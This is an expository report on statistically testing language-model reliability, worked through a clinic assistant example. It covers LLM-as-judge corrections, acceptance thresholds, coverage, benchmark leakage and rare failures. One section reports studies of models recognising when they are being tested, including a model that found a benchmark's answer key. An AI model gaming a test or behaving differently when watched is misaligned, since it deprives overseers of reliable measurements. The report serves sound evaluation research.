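In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend this correction for language-model judges, with a confidence interval based on the variance above. To make the interval accurate in small samples, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each of the judge's error rates, and about two of each to the counts behind the flagged share. In 10,000 simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labelled ones, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true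 rate about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never did. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the corrected intervals for six older models contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

These intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, far too wide for an acceptance test with a 5% limit. In one example, about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 10 points. But the estimated accuracy there is zero, and accuracy cannot be negative, so the lower half of the interval is cut off.

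Correction can also add more error than it removes. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, its raw verdicts ranked the six models correctly in 86% of trials, but the corrected verdicts did so in only 46%. With four times as many labels, the corrected verdicts did better, at 75% against 61%.

If doctors have to label outputs anyway, they could estimate the failure rate from their own labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when using the judge improves on that estimate. If the judge is equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable outputs, its accuracy has to exceed 85.4% for a system that fails half the time. By the same formula, it has to exceed 95.8% for a system that fails 5% of the time and 99.0% for one that fails 1%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

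### An acceptance test with a corrected threshold

An acceptance test needs a rule for passing as well as an estimate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build one from the same formula. The null hypothesis is the cautious one, that the system's failure rate is at or above the limit, L. The test has five steps:

1. People label a small sample of outputs, the judge grades the same sample, and the testers estimate s and f.
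2. The testers calculate the share of outputs that the judge would flag if the system were exactly at the limit: L′ = f + (s − f)·L.
3. The judge grades a large separate sample, and the testers record the share it flags, m.
4. The testers subtract a safety margin from L′ to get the threshold. For a 5% risk of false acceptance, the margin is 1.645 × √[L′(1 − L′)/n + L²·s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − L)²·f(1 − f)/n₀].
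5. The system passes if m is below the threshold.

Suppose the clinic's limit is 10%. The doctors have labelled 60 unacceptable answers, of which the judge flagged 54, and 240 acceptable ones, of which it flagged 12. Its estimated sensitivity is therefore 90% and its false-alarm rate 5%. The judge then grades 10,000 new answers. It would flag 13.5% of the answers from an assistant exactly at the limit. The margin depends on three uncertain quantities:

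| Uncertain quantity | Sample | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 10,000 judged answers | 6% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 60 unacceptable answers | 8% |
| Judge's false-alarm rate | 240 acceptable answers | 86% |

The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the margin is about 2.2 points and the threshold is about 11.3%. An assistant passes if the judge flags a smaller share of its outputs than this threshold, which corresponds to an estimated failure rate of about 7.4%.

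The doctors could instead have labelled 300 randomly chosen answers and ignored the judge. By the binomial formula, the assistant would pass with up to 21 failures (7%). An assistant that truly fails 5% of the time has about a 95% chance of passing this direct test and a 93% chance of passing the judge-based one, so using the judge on 10,000 answers did not improve the clinic's test.

A theorem by Feng and colleagues gives the general condition. With a large number of judged outputs, their test rejects fewer good systems than direct labelling does only if

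J² > [L²·s(1 − s)/p + (1 − L)²·f(1 − f)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)].

Here J² is 0.72. The right-hand side is 1.23 for an assistant that fails 5% of the time, and drops to 0.72 only when the failure rate reaches about 8%. The judge therefore helps only with assistants that fail between 8% and 10% of the time, which have at most about a one-in-three chance of passing either test.

Lowering the judge's false-alarm rate would change the result considerably. If it were 1% instead of 5%, an assistant that fails 7% of the time would have about a 97% chance of passing the judge-based test, compared with 56% for the direct test. Raising the judge's sensitivity would help the clinic much less, because sensitivity accounts for little of the margin.

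### How firm is the 5%?

Feng and colleagues write in their abstract that the method "theoretically guarantees finite-sample Type-I error control", which would mean that the risk of false acceptance is at most 5% whatever the sample sizes. Their theorem gives a weaker guarantee, limiting the risk to 5% plus an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, 1/√n₁ and 1/√n₀. It doesn't specify the constant in front of these terms. With 60 labelled failures, 1/√60 is 0.13, so the error term could be larger than 5%. This limit approaches 5% as all the samples grow, but a particular clinic can't tell from the theorem how close it is.

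The error term assumes the estimates follow a bell curve. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be inaccurate when the calibration set is tiny or failures are rare, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future improvement. A clinic can already use these exact bounds to get a guarantee, by splitting the 5% risk equally among an upper bound for the flagged share and lower bounds for sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, then using the worst combination. In the example, this lowers the threshold from 11.3% to about 9.4%, which corresponds to an estimated failure rate of about 5%. This is stricter than labelling the 300 answers directly, which allows 7%.

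In simulations and on real data, the approximate test kept close to its promised risk, with a false acceptance rate of about 5% or below. Feng and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations at each setting, with a limit of 25%, 100 labelled outputs and 10,000 judged ones. The real data included answers from Alpaca-7B, an old chatbot, to prompts that might elicit harmful content, and the output of small language models that classify abusive comments. Compared with direct labelling, the test rejected fewer good systems when the judge was accurate and more when it was poor. In simulations where the judge's sensitivity was 95%, this advantage disappeared once its false-alarm rate reached 50%. These results are good evidence that the method works when failures are common, but a clinic would rarely tolerate a limit of 25%.

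One example shows how a small calibration set can mislead. A hate-speech classifier was wrong 41% of the time, and the limit was 30%. The classifier had got 17 of the 25 calibration cases right, but the judge flagged nine of those 17 as errors, giving an estimated false-alarm rate of 53%. The testers therefore expected the judge to flag 67% of the outputs of a system at the limit. It flagged only 45% of this classifier's outputs, so the classifier passed. Overestimating the false-alarm rate is dangerous because the test then discounts flags on real failures as false alarms.

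Testers can add to the risk by trying several judges on the calibration set and keeping the one that looks best. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on separate data.

### Borrowing error rates from another system

In the worked example, 60 of the 300 labelled answers were unacceptable. If the doctors had drawn these answers at random from the assistant under test, its failure rate would be about 20%, and they could have rejected it without using the judge. The clinic must therefore have collected many of the failures elsewhere, perhaps from an earlier version of the assistant.

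Lee and colleagues show that the calibration set may contain a different share of failures from the system under test, as long as the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same for both. If this assumption holds, the clinic can also keep using its labels when the assistant changes, which is the correction's main practical advantage over direct labelling. Edwards and colleagues suggest that in disease surveys, the lack of suitable error rates may be the largest barrier to using the correction.

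Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges' J varied widely with the subject and with the model that had written the answers:

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
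|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single calibration set, Gemma 3 appeared to be 33.0 points less accurate with Mistral Large as the judge and 21.8 points less accurate with Gemma 4. Both 95% intervals lay entirely below zero, so the wrong result looked certain. The raw verdicts also favoured Qwen 2.5, but by only 12.7 and 11.5 points. The correction made the mistake bigger because it divides any mismatch in the error rates by J. Using a separate calibration set for each model removed the false certainty but made the intervals too wide to be useful, running from −64 to +53 points for Mistral Large.

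Fiedler recommends checking that J is reasonably high and similar for both models before sharing a calibration set. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the data were compatible with an equal J for both models. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero, when the two models were almost equal. The check can show that a calibration set is unsuitable, but passing it is weak evidence that the set is suitable.

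An acceptance test assesses only one system, but it runs the same risk if its calibration set comes from another system. Suppose the clinic's new assistant writes in a more polished style, and the judge's false-alarm rate for it is 2% instead of the 5% measured on the old version. If the new assistant fails exactly 10% of the time, the judge will flag about 10.8% of its answers on average, below the threshold of 11.3%. The assistant would then have about a 63% chance of passing, although the test was supposed to limit that chance to 5%.

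### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative avoids the assumption by using labels from the system under test. As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, human labels alone give a noisy estimate because there are few of them, and the judge's verdicts alone give a biased one. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human estimate and uses the judge to reduce the noise:

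estimate = h + λ·(m − m_c),

where h is the failure rate that people found in a random labelled sample, m_c is the share of the same sample that the judge flagged, and m is the share that it flagged in the large sample. The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets.

Suppose the doctors label 300 random answers from the new assistant and reject 18 of them (6%). The judge flags 11% of these 300 answers but only 10% of the 10,000 others. The labelled answers were probably slightly worse than usual, so the estimate should come down by λ times the one-point difference. The original method sets λ to 1, which gives 5%. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate, which is about 0.5 here and gives 5.5%.

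The judge's mistakes don't bias the result, because they affect m and m_c equally and cancel out on average. If the judge is useless, PPI++ sets λ close to zero, leaving the human estimate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated the lead at 13 to 15 points. Three of its four intervals excluded the true value. Feng and colleagues found that the method usually rejected fewer good systems than their own test. They still prefer theirs because it explicitly estimates sensitivity and false alarms, which helps testers choose a judge. Both groups of methods fell short of an ideal test given the judge's exact error rates.

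The gain is modest for a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the assistant fails 5% of the time, 300 labels with the judge's help are worth about 500 without it. The clinic has to label a new sample for each version of the assistant. Fiedler shows that reusing another system's labels would require setting λ to 1/J, which turns the method back into Rogan and Gladen's correction.

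Prediction-powered inference also needs care when failures are rare. For an assistant that fails once in 2,000 answers, 300 labels with the same judge's help tell us as much as about 302 labels without it. The usual test is also unsafe here because it relies on the bell-curve approximation that Bowyer and colleagues criticised. If the doctors find no failures in their sample, PPI++ sets λ to zero and the assistant passes whatever failure limit is set, however small the sample.

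### A limit of one in a thousand

Suppose the clinic wants a limit of 0.1% for dangerous advice and applies the test by Feng and colleagues with the same judge and the same samples. The judge would flag 5.085% of the answers from an assistant exactly at the limit and 5% of the answers from a flawless one. This difference of 0.085 percentage points is far smaller than the safety margin of about 2.3 points. The threshold is therefore about 2.7%, and even a flawless assistant will normally fail because the judge's false-alarm rate is well above that. A flawless assistant would pass only about 6% of the time, through luck in the calibration set, hardly more often than an assistant at the limit.

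More data would fix this only at an absurd cost. For a flawless assistant to have an even chance of passing, the margin must shrink to 0.085 points. Even with unlimited judged answers, this requires

1.645 × √[0.05 × 0.95/n₀] ≈ 0.00085,

so the doctors would have to label roughly 178,000 acceptable answers. If the judge graded only 10,000 answers, no calibration set would be large enough, because chance variation in the flagged share alone would exceed the difference. By the rule of three, the doctors could instead label about 3,000 random answers directly. A flawless assistant would pass that test every time.

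The theorem by Feng and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. For an assistant that fails once in 2,000 answers, the right-hand side of their condition is about 95, while J² cannot exceed 1. When failures are rare, the condition roughly requires the judge's false-alarm rate to be lower than the system's failure rate, which here means fewer than one false alarm in 2,000 acceptable answers. No statistical correction can make up for false alarms that outnumber the failures a hundred to one.

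### Having people read every flagged output

The clinic can remove the judge's false alarms instead of estimating how many there are. The judge grades 10,000 answers, and doctors read every answer it flags and count only the failures they confirm. Medical screening has long worked this way. As Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, the confirmatory test usually goes only to people who test positive.

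The false-alarm rate now affects only the doctors' workload. A random answer becomes a confirmed failure with probability s·p, because it has to be unacceptable and the judge has to catch it. Suppose the doctors confirm no failures. If the clinic assigns half of its 5% risk to this part of the test, the upper bound is

s·p ≤ ln(40)/10,000, or about 0.037%.

The clinic uses the other half to show that the judge's sensitivity is at least 80%, which requires the judge to catch at least 55 of 60 known failures. Dividing 0.037% by 0.8 then gives a failure rate of at most 0.046%, below 0.05%, with 95% confidence overall.

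If the judge has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the doctors would read about 500 flagged answers, plus the 60 known failures. Without the judge, they would have to read about 6,500 answers to reach the same bound.

Requiring no confirmed failures would reject many good assistants. One that fails once in 10,000 answers would pass only about 41% of the time if the judge's sensitivity were 90%. With a failure-rate limit of 0.1%, the clinic can allow up to two confirmed failures, as long as it sets this rule in advance. An assistant at the limit would then pass less than 2% of the time, and the one that fails once in 10,000 answers would pass about 94% of the time.

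Doctors make mistakes too, and a doctor who has just dismissed 200 false alarms may dismiss a real failure. The clinic should therefore measure the sensitivity of the whole procedure by mixing known failures into the answers before the judge grades them. Each counts as caught only if the judge flags it and a doctor confirms it.

The calculation assumes that the judge is as sensitive to unknown failures as to known ones. This is doubtful, because failures nobody has noticed may well be harder for a judge to catch. If the 60 known failures are blatant, like the ones MagicSchool planted, the measured sensitivity will be too high. Failures from real complaints or from doctors' reviews of random answers are better, though these also leave out whatever patients and doctors overlooked.

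If the judge's sensitivity were 40% instead of 80%, the bound would double to about 0.09%, which still meets a limit of 0.1%. It would exceed the limit only if the true sensitivity were below about 37%. The corrected threshold tolerates much less error, because being wrong about the false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point is larger than the difference the threshold has to detect.

A second judge can help estimate the first judge's sensitivity if both grade the same answers and make their mistakes independently. The estimate is the share of the second judge's confirmed failures that the first judge also caught. But judges tend to miss the same failures, so this estimate will usually be too high, and a good assistant may produce too few confirmed failures to calculate it.

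Neither method can detect a kind of failure that every judge misses. If one answer in 500 were dangerous in a way the judges never flagged, 10,000 answers would contain about 20 such answers, and the doctors would see none of them. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, the doctors would have to read about 1,500 randomly chosen answers that the judges had passed.

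## Can a test set cover an open-ended range of uses?

Every bound so far assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what users will ask. No test set can contain every possible question, so people ask whether it "covers" enough of them, which can mean three things. *List coverage* is the share of a written list, such as topics or languages, that the tests include. *Use coverage* is the share of real requests that resemble something in the tests. *Failure coverage* is the share of a system's possible failures that the testers have looked for.

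Only use coverage supports a claim about the failure rate, and the surest way to get it is to draw real requests at random, without any list. The 59-case rule holds even if patients ask a clinic's assistant a million kinds of question and the sample contains only 50 of them. Only about one such sample in 500 would miss a kind of question that makes up 10% of use. The missing kinds are therefore probably rare, and rare kinds add little to the overall failure rate.

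List coverage does not account for how often each item occurs. Failure coverage has an unknown denominator, because the total includes failures that nobody has found yet.

### Sampling in proportion to use

Software engineers describe how a system is used with an *operational profile*, which gives the probability of each kind of request and of the conditions under which it arrives. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to language models and separates two purposes of testing. Debug testing favours hard or suspicious cases, to find failures that developers can fix. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use and estimates how often it fails.

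A system with many faults can still be reliable. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

Testers can sample some requests more heavily than they occur, as long as they correct for it afterwards. Suppose 2% of a clinic's requests are emergencies, and the assistant fails on 20% of those and 1% of the rest. Its failure rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.4%. In a test with equal numbers of emergencies and other requests, it would fail on 10.5% of cases. To recover the 1.4%, testers need to weight each group's failure rate by its share of requests in the operational profile. The weighted figure does not follow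 a binomial distribution, so the 59-case rule does not apply to it directly.

The weights usually come from a log of past requests, and a short log is consistent with many usage profiles. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) therefore uses a set of plausible profiles in its calculation instead of a single estimate. An acceptance test could use the least favourable profile in the set.

Free text has no built-in categories, so testers often use software to group it. An *embedding* turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and a clustering program then finds groups. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for bank assistants that answer from a fixed collection of documents. The method clusters the documents, samples passages from each cluster, and has a language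 model write questions about them.

That procedure covers the topics in the bank's documents, which may differ from what its customers ask about. It leaves out questions that no document addresses, which are the kind that might lead an assistant to invent an answer. Clustering logged requests instead avoids this problem, and sampling each cluster in proportion to its size then approximates the operational profile.

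### Covering a list

When testers have no log, they can list the factors that might matter and test combinations of them. The number of combinations grows quickly, but a *covering array* keeps the test small by including every combination of any two factors, or of any t factors for a larger t. With four factors of three values each, there are 81 full combinations, but these nine tests contain every pair of values:

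| Test | Language | Patient | Urgency | Length of message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Child | Routine | Short |
| 2 | English | Adult | This week | Medium |
| 3 | English | Over 75 | Emergency | Long |
| 4 | Spanish | Child | This week | Long |
| 5 | Spanish | Adult | Emergency | Short |
| 6 | Spanish | Over 75 | Routine | Medium |
| 7 | Polish | Child | Emergency | Medium |
| 8 | Polish | Adult | Routine | Long |
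| 9 | Polish | Over 75 | This week | Short |

*TestifAI* (2026) points out that the method assumes most failures need only a few factors to coincide. If the assistant fails only when a Spanish speaker over 75 has an emergency, these nine tests will miss that failure. For any three factors, they include 9 of the 27 combinations.

The guarantee also depends on how testers define the factors. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about altered images, gives an example. If every altered image is a value of one factor and every altered text is a value of another, covering all pairs means testing every combination of image and text. Treating the kind and the strength of an alteration as separate factors allows a much smaller test, but with a weaker guarantee.

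One run may be enough to show how ordinary software handles a combination, but it shows very little about how a language model does, because thousands of different messages fit the description "Spanish, adult, emergency, short". Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which reformatting prompts without changing their meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, now an old model, by up to 76 percentage points.

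Behavioural test lists, such as the one in the CheckList method, start from abilities instead of factors. A clinic's list might include understanding negation ("I am not pregnant") and converting dose units. These lists are good for catching known weaknesses that return after an update. But whoever writes the list decides how many tests each ability gets, so a score of 95% doesn't mean the system will fail 5% of the time in use.

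Metamorphic tests, which check whether related inputs give consistent outputs, also work from a list of relations. Terragni refers to a catalogue of 191 relations, of which his group tested 36, or 19%. That percentage does not measure the share of faults they found. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, the violation rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation, so the average depends heavily on which relations the researchers chose. *LLMORPH* reports that between 0% and 70% of violations were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task.

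### Neuron coverage

Researchers once hoped to measure a test set's coverage by looking inside the model. Programmers routinely check what share of a program's code their tests have run, and *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a counterpart for neural networks called *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. DeepXplore searched for inputs that raised this share and made similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including cases where self-driving models would have steered into guard rails.

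But the errors did not show that neuron coverage made the search work. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) report in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that coverage-driven methods found fewer defects than methods that followed the network's gradients directly towards errors. *D-Score* (2023) summarises other studies in which raising coverage led to fewer detected defects and to inputs that were less natural.

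The measure does no better on language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of it on five small or old models built on the transformer architecture, which today's language models also use. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. Coverage rose with the variety of the inputs in most of their comparisons, but variety can be measured in ways that take less computation. Even if coverage were reliably linked to errors, it would help testers search for failures but would not give them a failure rate, because a neuron that is active in half of all conversations counts the same as one that is active in a single conversation.

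### How much use is still unseen?

Suppose the clinic lists the request types in its log and writes its test questions from that list. It then needs to know how often patients will make a type of request that isn't on the list. This probability is called the *missing mass*. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate it, now known as the Good–Turing estimate.

The clinic has sorted 2,000 logged requests into types, and 60 types occur exactly once. If we remove one request at random and treat it as the next to arrive, its type will be new only if no other request shares it, which is true of 60 of the 2,000. So about 3% of future requests should be of types not yet seen.

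The algebra confirms this. Let type y have probability p_y. A new request is of an unseen type if it is of some type y that none of the previous n requests belonged to, so the expected missing mass is

E[Mₙ] = Σ p_y(1 − p_y)ⁿ.

A type occurs exactly once in n + 1 requests if one of them is of that type and the other n are not. This can happen in n + 1 ways, so the expected number of types that occur once, f₁, is

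E[f₁] = (n + 1) · Σ p_y(1 − p_y)ⁿ.

Dividing by n + 1 gives the missing mass exactly. *Forking* (2026) also uses this identity. In practice, people divide the count from n requests by n, which makes almost no difference when n is 2,000.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound for this estimate that holds for any distribution of types. For 2,000 requests at 95% confidence, the bound is about 11 percentage points either way. Typical errors are much smaller, but the clinic can get a tighter bound by fixing its list of types and then sorting 1,000 later requests. The number that fit no type on the list follows the binomial distribution, so if 30 don't fit, the exact upper bound on the unseen share is about 4%.

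A 3% gap matters because the assistant might fail on every unseen type. To show that the assistant's overall failure rate is below 5%, the clinic would have to show a rate of about 2.1% or less on the listed types, since 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.021 is about 0.05. That takes 144 failure-free cases instead of 59, even if the 3% is exactly right.

The result also depends on how finely the clinic sorts its requests, as these invented counts show:

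| How the clinic sorts the same 2,000 requests | Types that occur once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| By department | 0 | 0% |
| By topic | 60 | 3% |
| By topic, drug, age group and medical history | 700 | 35% |
| By exact wording | 1,940 | 97% |

None of these figures is wrong. If the clinic sorts requests by department, the test set includes every type, but one department's requests can range from trivial to fatal, so a few tests per department would prove little. If it sorts by wording, nearly every request counts as unseen, including harmless paraphrases, which *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes will inflate the estimate. The useful level of detail is the one at which requests of the same type are about equally hard for the assistant, and the clinic can find it only by testing.

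In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) split 14 activities in real motion-sensor data into 44 and then 78 types by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. As the types became finer, the share of data in thinly covered types rose. Among 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, about 95% fell into types with fewer than five examples. The researchers calculated these figures from observed frequencies, which give unseen types zero probability, so the real gaps are probably larger.

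The derivation assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the logged ones. If a newspaper reports a drug recall tomorrow, half of the clinic's requests could be of a new type, and no count of types in the old log could have predicted that.

### Leaked test questions

Even a well-chosen test set loses its value if the model has trained on it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked questions in four public *base models*, which have learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved problems and one to solve, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other problems from the same test, with their answers, though none were in its input. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark this way, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

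When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four. The lower figure doesn't measure ERNIE's ability exactly, because ERNIE would probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway and the search may have missed some leaks.

Assistants trained further for practical tasks show signs of the same problem. One coding benchmark includes a request for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its hidden tests check the range of each voice. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the instructions, it included all four ranges, which the instructions never mention. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for an earlier Kimi model. On a different set of 89 coding tasks, altering the requirements or starting code lowered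 Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, so leakage may not account for all of these drops.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, give a more controlled estimate. They analysed small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and compared accuracy on the original wording with accuracy on paraphrases. The leak inflated accuracy by about 19 percentage points. But among 47 older public models, switching to paraphrases hardly changed the ranking.

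A stable ranking is little help in acceptance testing, because a score inflated by 19 points could make a 20% failure rate look like 1%. A clinic can avoid most of this risk by drawing test questions from its own records and keeping the questions private, as long as the model's developer does not train on the clinic's traffic.

### Testing again on the same questions

Developers can also fit a system to a test without training on it, by making changes and keeping whichever version scores best. The effect usually seems to be modest. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small classifiers and compared choosing their settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. Using the test set inflated the results but barely changed the rankings, and in 20 of 24 combinations of model and data set, the average gain was smaller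 than the normal variation between runs.

Searching for better prompts can inflate scores more. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used software to search for good prompts for 11 language models, then scored the candidate prompts on a pool of exam questions. Reporting the best prompt's score on the same questions used to select it overstated performance by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points on average, depending on the subject and search method. Part of that gap arises because the reference score they compared it with averages over several good prompts instead of using only the best one.

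The effects can be much larger when someone deliberately exploits the feedback. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions each. In the worst tenth of trials, the gap between scores on the reused questions and scores on fresh ones was at least 8.4 points on average when the feedback included results on separate tasks, and 4.1 points when it gave only overall records. They leave open how often this happens in normal development. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a simulation in which a developer privately tested 20 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, published only the best, and gained about 50 rating points.

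An acceptance test is especially easy to spoil because it has few questions. A developer who sees which of 59 answers failed can fix those, and the next version will pass the same test whatever its true failure rate. Using new questions for each version prevents this, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of passing. If a developer submits ten versions that each fail 5% of the time, and each is tested on 59 new questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. The clinic can keep the total risk at 5% by allowing 0.5% for each of the ten attempts, which raises the requirement to 104 clean answers per attempt.

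### When use changes

A system's failure rate can change when users ask different questions, even if the system stays the same. Zhao cites results in which GPT-4o, an older model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. At those scores, it would fail about 13% of the time if nine in ten questions were the easier kind, and about 27% of the time if half were.

These mixtures are hypothetical. The scores come from the framework in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which builds its operational profiles from benchmarks because no records of real use were available. There are few direct measurements of how much an assistant's failure rate changes as its users change. This is a serious gap because the arithmetic easily produces large effects.

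A clinic that records results separately for each type of request can reweight them when the mixture changes, without a new test, but only for types it has already tested. It can also decide in advance when to run a new test, such as when more than 5% of a month's requests fit no type on its list.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

A test sample may match real requests in subject and still differ in ways a model can detect. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They measured *AUROC*, the probability that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

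A model that can tell, when asked, whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently in tests, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but adding or removing such remarks in the reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects on their answers. Tests that are easy to recognise may also be those where the safe answer is obvious, which would explain the association even if recognising a test does not change behaviour.

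Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested cannot settle whether knowledge of testing affected its score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, even though the models never mentioned a test. At least one test result has also clearly been spoiled. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, found the answer key to BrowseComp, a test of web research.

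Even partial recognition could matter. If a system never failed in the half of test cases it recognised, and failed at its usual rate of 5% in the rest, it would pass the 59-case test 22% of the time instead of 5%. The best protection is to grade a random sample of real conversations, because these contain no signs of a test for the system to recognise.

### A narrow product and a general assistant

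Zhao's example of a narrow product is an assistant that handles billing disputes. It can read a customer's account summary and the company's policies, and can recommend passing a case to staff, but cannot change an account. The proposed acceptance criterion requires the 95% upper bound on the probability of a severe failure in a conversation to be below 2.5%. Severe failures include seriously wrong billing advice and the disclosure of private data. The 2.5% figure is only an illustration, and Zhao does not report a test, but one can work out what the strongest test would be.

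The company would send a random selection of real customers with billing disputes to the new assistant, with staff ready to take over. Every conversation counts, including those where the customer turns out to want something else, and any severe failure counts even if staff correct it. If 119 conversations produce no severe failure, the exact upper bound on the severe failure rate is just under 2.5%. The company doesn't need a complete list of possible disputes, because real customers bring them in their natural proportions. Nobody wrote the questions in advance, so they cannot have leaked, and they look like ordinary use to the assistant because they come from customers with real disputes.

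The remaining assumption is that next month's disputes will resemble this month's. This is fairly safe for billing, and the company can check it by comparing the mix of disputes each month and retesting after a change in prices, policies or the assistant itself. The test would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 disputes, but the criterion does not require detecting failures that rare.

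The same arithmetic works for a general assistant. If 119 random conversations contain no severe failure, the assistant's average rate of severe failure is also below 2.5%. But that average combines homework, legal questions, poems and code. Any use that accounts for less than 2.5% of conversations could fail every time without pushing the average above 2.5%. At the 0.01% share that Anthropic reported for voting advice, 119 random conversations would have about a 1% chance of including one such request.

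Testing each use separately restores the argument, but a thousand uses would need 119,000 clean conversations and a definition of severe failure for each use. A thousand is also a low count for an assistant that has more than a billion possible purposes when they are sorted finely enough. The assumption of stable use is weaker too, because people find new purposes for a general assistant whenever it gains an ability, and earlier logs don't contain them. The developer can therefore bound the average over recent use, but a company that builds the same model into a billing service and a clinic that uses it to answer patients would each need their own test.

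## How much testing would show that serious failures are rare?

A failure rate that looks tiny in a test can still mean many failures in a large service. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them sent ten messages a week and one answer in a million were seriously harmful, the service would give 12,000 seriously harmful answers a week. By the rule of three, testers would need to grade about 3 million outputs without finding a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million. Grading them at one a minute would take a doctor about 25 years of full-time work. To show that the service produces less than one failure a week, testers would need 36 billion outputs without a failure, which is three weeks of its entire traffic.

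Researchers have tried to reduce the testing needed by combining test results with what they already know about the system, or by extrapolating from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure.

### What aircraft engineers found

In 1993, Butler and Finelli examined this problem for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the software would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take an average of about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

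Developers usually repair the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether the trend in failure rates after each repair could replace some of the testing. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth, and the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

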